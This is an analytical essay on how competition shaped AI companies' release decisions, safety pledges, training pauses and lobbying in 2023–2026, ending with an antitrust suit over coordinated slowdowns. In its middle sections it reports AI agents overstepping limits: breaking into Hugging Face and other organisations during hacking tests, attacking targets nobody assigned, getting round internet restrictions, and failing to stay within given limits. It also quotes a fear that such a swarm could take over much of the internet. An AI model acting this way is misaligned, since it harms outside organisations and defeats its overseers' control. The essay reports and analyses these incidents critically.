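Some faults appear only when very many people use a product. If a chatbot does something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and if each had held one conversation, the fault would have appeared about ten times. Microsoft found and limited Bing's strange behaviour within ten days of launch. Its own staff might have taken far longer to think of the conversations that Roose and others had.

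This is a reason to let the public use a model, but not necessarily to release it to everyone at once. In the same example, 500,000 conversations would give more than a 99% chance of seeing the fault. A company could get most of the benefit by using a waiting list, as Microsoft did with Bing, and could still slow down.

Early release also gives governments and the public something concrete to react to. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, hundreds of researchers and executives had publicly warned about the dangers of AI. If the companies had kept their chatbots private, officials would have known much less about what the chatbots could do. The direct harm from the launches of 2022 and 2023 seems to have been modest. Bing's chatbot disturbed some users, and Alphabet's shares had recovered by May 2023.

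The record looks worse in later years. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026) notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over alleged harm to users' mental health. In one of them, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court has yet tested these claims. They concern harm that builds up over months of conversation, so a week of testing would be unlikely to reveal it, and a rapid public launch would reveal it only after people had been hurt.

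Critics also count the harm a launch does by pushing competitors to release early. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the contest "a race to the bottom" in which companies release products before anyone fully understands them. The harm from ChatGPT's early release therefore includes Bard's early release, and the harm from both includes the pressure on companies that came later. OpenAI's gain was large and has lasted. The technical lead has changed hands many times, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, but ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Other companies learned from OpenAI's success that launching first brings an advantage, even to a company that misjudged the rival it was trying to beat.

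The argument from public testing also depends on being able to correct a fault after users find it. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations overnight, but it could not have recalled instructions for a weapon once a user had copied them, or undone a break-in by an AI agent.

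## Safety pledges and training delays among competing developers, 2025–2026

By 2025 the leading AI companies had published policies on which safeguards a model needs once it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. No US federal law required these policies. In principle, such a policy protects a company from the kind of pressure that led Google to release Bard, because its managers decide how careful to be before a rival gives them a reason to be less careful. But managers who expect rivals to be less careful have a reason to write an exception into the policy.

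### Rules that depend on a rival

OpenAI put its exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. If another developer builds or releases a model at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
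- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

The exception makes sense when anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, because OpenAI then prevents little harm by refusing the same request. This argument is much weaker when the rival has built the model but not released it, because criminals cannot use it yet.

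The duty to stay more careful than the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61%, and a rival with the same exception could not drop at all, since it would already be the less careful of the two. But if OpenAI wrongly believed that the rival blocked only 30%, it might drop to 31%. The rival could then drop to 32%, about half its original level.

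OpenAI also judges its rival's conduct itself. Under the framework, an internal group of safety staff advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a board committee oversees them. They can test a rival's released model and read its published safety reports, but they cannot see how the rival monitors its customers and would usually learn about an unreleased model only through leaks or rumours, like the ones OpenAI heard about Claude in 2022.

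Anthropic began with a stricter rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of these frameworks. The company promised to hold a model back until it had adequate safeguards, and to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without fully defining the fourth, as it had promised to do. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old rule. The company's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, but a linked document did.

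In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

This rule depends on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is, which is hard to know when companies hide their newest models. If Anthropic's best model were four months ahead of anything its rivals had released, but the rivals might be hiding three months of work, it could be sure of only a one-month lead. Anthropic would then have a reason not to pause, and so would its rivals, who could see that they were behind.

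A supporter of the change could answer that Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure anyway, and that a modest promise is better than an unreliable one. This reasonably defends Anthropic's honesty, but it gives competitors less reason to expect restraint.

### The letter, the pauses and the first essay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement on slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as of 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the statement's text and a later total of 1,224.

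The employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), these tools would verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. People in a trust dilemma ask for this kind of verification and common rules.

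Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. He also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

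On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped outside evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

Google had a similar problem that outsiders did not know about. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Rivals can therefore also overestimate one another's safety, as a competitor assessing Google's record in August would have done.

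On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and attacking targets nobody had assigned them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

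He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how dangerous ones would behave. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators immediately.

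Altman agreed the same day, writing that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would also admit evaluators. Hassabis expressed support. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Trump refused to slow down, and Chinese state media called the proposal a way to hold China back.

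Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only reply that anyone could later check. Musk gave up nothing by agreeing.

OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

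Three days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. KTVU reported that researchers at the company had raised the concerns. OpenAI's leaders sided with the people who wanted to wait in September 2026, whereas Google's leaders had approved Bard in 2023 despite their reviewers' warnings.

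### What staff and leaders disagreed about

The most serious disagreement was over whether a company that fears self-improving AI should build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

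Amodei responded on 30 November in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that it could be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei did not explain why he thought Anthropic could build it safely, or how the company would find out if it could not.

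Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, published on 26 October, gives Coxon's side some support. Zvi's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's central plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. The company also told investors that, apart from admitting evaluators, pacing would have to be industry-wide. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

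### Six weeks

On the day he published his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment with human values, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He also said no incident had prompted the delay.

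Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company says it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work during the delay and was moving more than 100 others. It also says it built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The six-week delay is large compared with the gaps between companies. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead. But Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which UA.News says will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all.

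Those six weeks also represent more progress than they would have a year earlier. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, six weeks brings as much progress as 8 to 18 weeks did the previous year. The researchers attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI.

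Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model for work meant to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

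Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that stop a nuclear reactor from running away. The size of the wait's effect depends on how often companies train new models. In the table, each model lets researchers work 50% faster than with the one before, and they use the best model available to them until the wait ends.

| Length of the wait | Research lost if new models come every four months | Research lost if they come every month |
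|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 16% |
| 60 days | 17% | 56% |
| 90 days | 25% | 70% |

The 14-day rule would barely slow a company that trains a new model three times a year. A 60-day wait would have a strong effect just when the cycle of improvement was speeding up, which is when Amodei thinks it would be most dangerous. A company that adopted the longer wait alone would bear the whole loss.

Anthropic had earlier kept Mythos, its strongest model at the time, from general release between February and June 2026. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to the blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced the model in April.

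The year's main pauses differ in how much an outsider could check.

| What the company held back | How long | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general release of Mythos | February to June | When the model came out, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI, some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer | Only OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI, training and testing of its most capable models with tools | From September | Only OpenAI's word |
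| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | Whether the model came out |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | A disclosure in its prospectus |

### What rivals did meanwhile

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which society could raise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. They added that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

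Altman and Brockman described the problem that OpenAI's 2025 exception does not solve. To help with it, OpenAI began publishing the perplexity of its models, which it called the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

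But companies calculate the figure differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. For example, models break text into pieces of different sizes. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 400 bits. If one splits the passage into 120 pieces, its perplexity is about 10, and if the other splits it into 150, its perplexity is about 6. A company could therefore look more advanced than its rival just because its model used smaller pieces. Tech Trenches also criticised the statement for naming no threshold, timetable or enforcer.

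Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source because it is a reposted news commentary, lists four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. One critic contrasted Google's apparent progress towards self-improving AI with Amodei's plea for the government to stop it.

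The contrast is unfair to Google in one respect, because Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two updated models on 9 November. Pacing, as Amodei proposed it, does not rule out releases, so a release does not show whether a company kept its word. Hassabis had endorsed pacing without promising any particular delay, so rivals could not tell whether Google was holding back.

### Can anyone believe a private schedule?

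Tech Trenches makes the strongest case against treating Anthropic's delay as restraint. Outsiders never saw the original pretraining date and won't see pretraining start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. As with Claude in 2022, a company that was not ready could also cite safety. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

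The prospectus is partial evidence that the delay was real. Five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. A false statement in the prospectus could have led to lawsuits, so even the blogger at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus does not show how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway.

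Embedded evaluators could answer much of the objection. Under Amodei's plan, they would have employee-like access, so they could compare the training schedule with what the computers were doing and report that a company had kept its word without publishing its secrets. He took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Fudenberg and Koh suggested the same remedy.

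The evaluators have had less access than he promised. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let them in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not shown them everything an employee would see. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report on the company before publication, so rivals had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not read. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgement, since METR does not gain from Anthropic's sales.

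Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reward delays, announcing one does little to show that a company cares about safety, because a company that did not care would have the same incentive to announce one. However, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

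Rivals who believe Anthropic's promise to wait until January know how long they have to gain ground. A dated promise about Claude would have had the same drawback in 2022.

Amodei has a different account of how restraint spreads, which he calls a race to the top: companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators on the same day Anthropic did is the best evidence for this view. He admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because rivals also copy the race to superintelligence.

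### Incumbents and the share sale

Smaller developers suspect that the leaders want to slow down because they are ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that a freeze would let the company with the strongest model dominate the market. He estimated that his institute was about six months behind. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would protect the few laboratories that already had the most computing power and money.

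These are good objections to a freeze on everyone, but Amodei does not propose one. He prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. This rule would let Bellamy's institute catch up while the leaders waited at the threshold. But once there, the institute would face the same waiting periods and have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion from its share sale. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objected that Amodei said little about who would restrain the regulators.

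David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", saying it wants rules that would hold back newer rivals. The journalist Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said about the dangers of AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas the debate over AI rules is public.

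Anthropic did some of its lobbying in private. In October 2026 Politico reported on a bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety laws. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws.

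Amodei goes much further in his November essay, where he wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass. The draft is still better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept, because its lobbyists did not write it for the public.

The timing of the share sale raises a similar suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and Tech Trenches notes that the company's warnings during 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a fundraising step. But a company trying to impress investors with its restraint would be unlikely to list the delay as a risk factor before the sale and publish the essay afterwards. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest, but says a reader can believe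 Amodei and still find important flaws in the plan.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is mainly the public statements exchanged on 12 September and the employees' letter of July (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

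The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, but they call an agreement between rivals a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, but rivals who behave alike have not necessarily made one. The statements of 12 September seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, since they set no speed, date or penalty. The letter is even weaker evidence, because employees signed it, not the companies, and they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

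The suit could still make pacing harder. A company that delays a model alone takes no legal risk but loses ground to its rivals. If it first asks those rivals whether they will wait too, it may learn what it needs to know but also create evidence for the plaintiffs. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal rules but did not need an exemption or a new law to begin giving others confidence in its safety work. A company can admit evaluators and publish test results without any private deal, as OpenAI went on to do with its perplexity figures, but a joint limit on training speed is much closer to what the plaintiffs describe.
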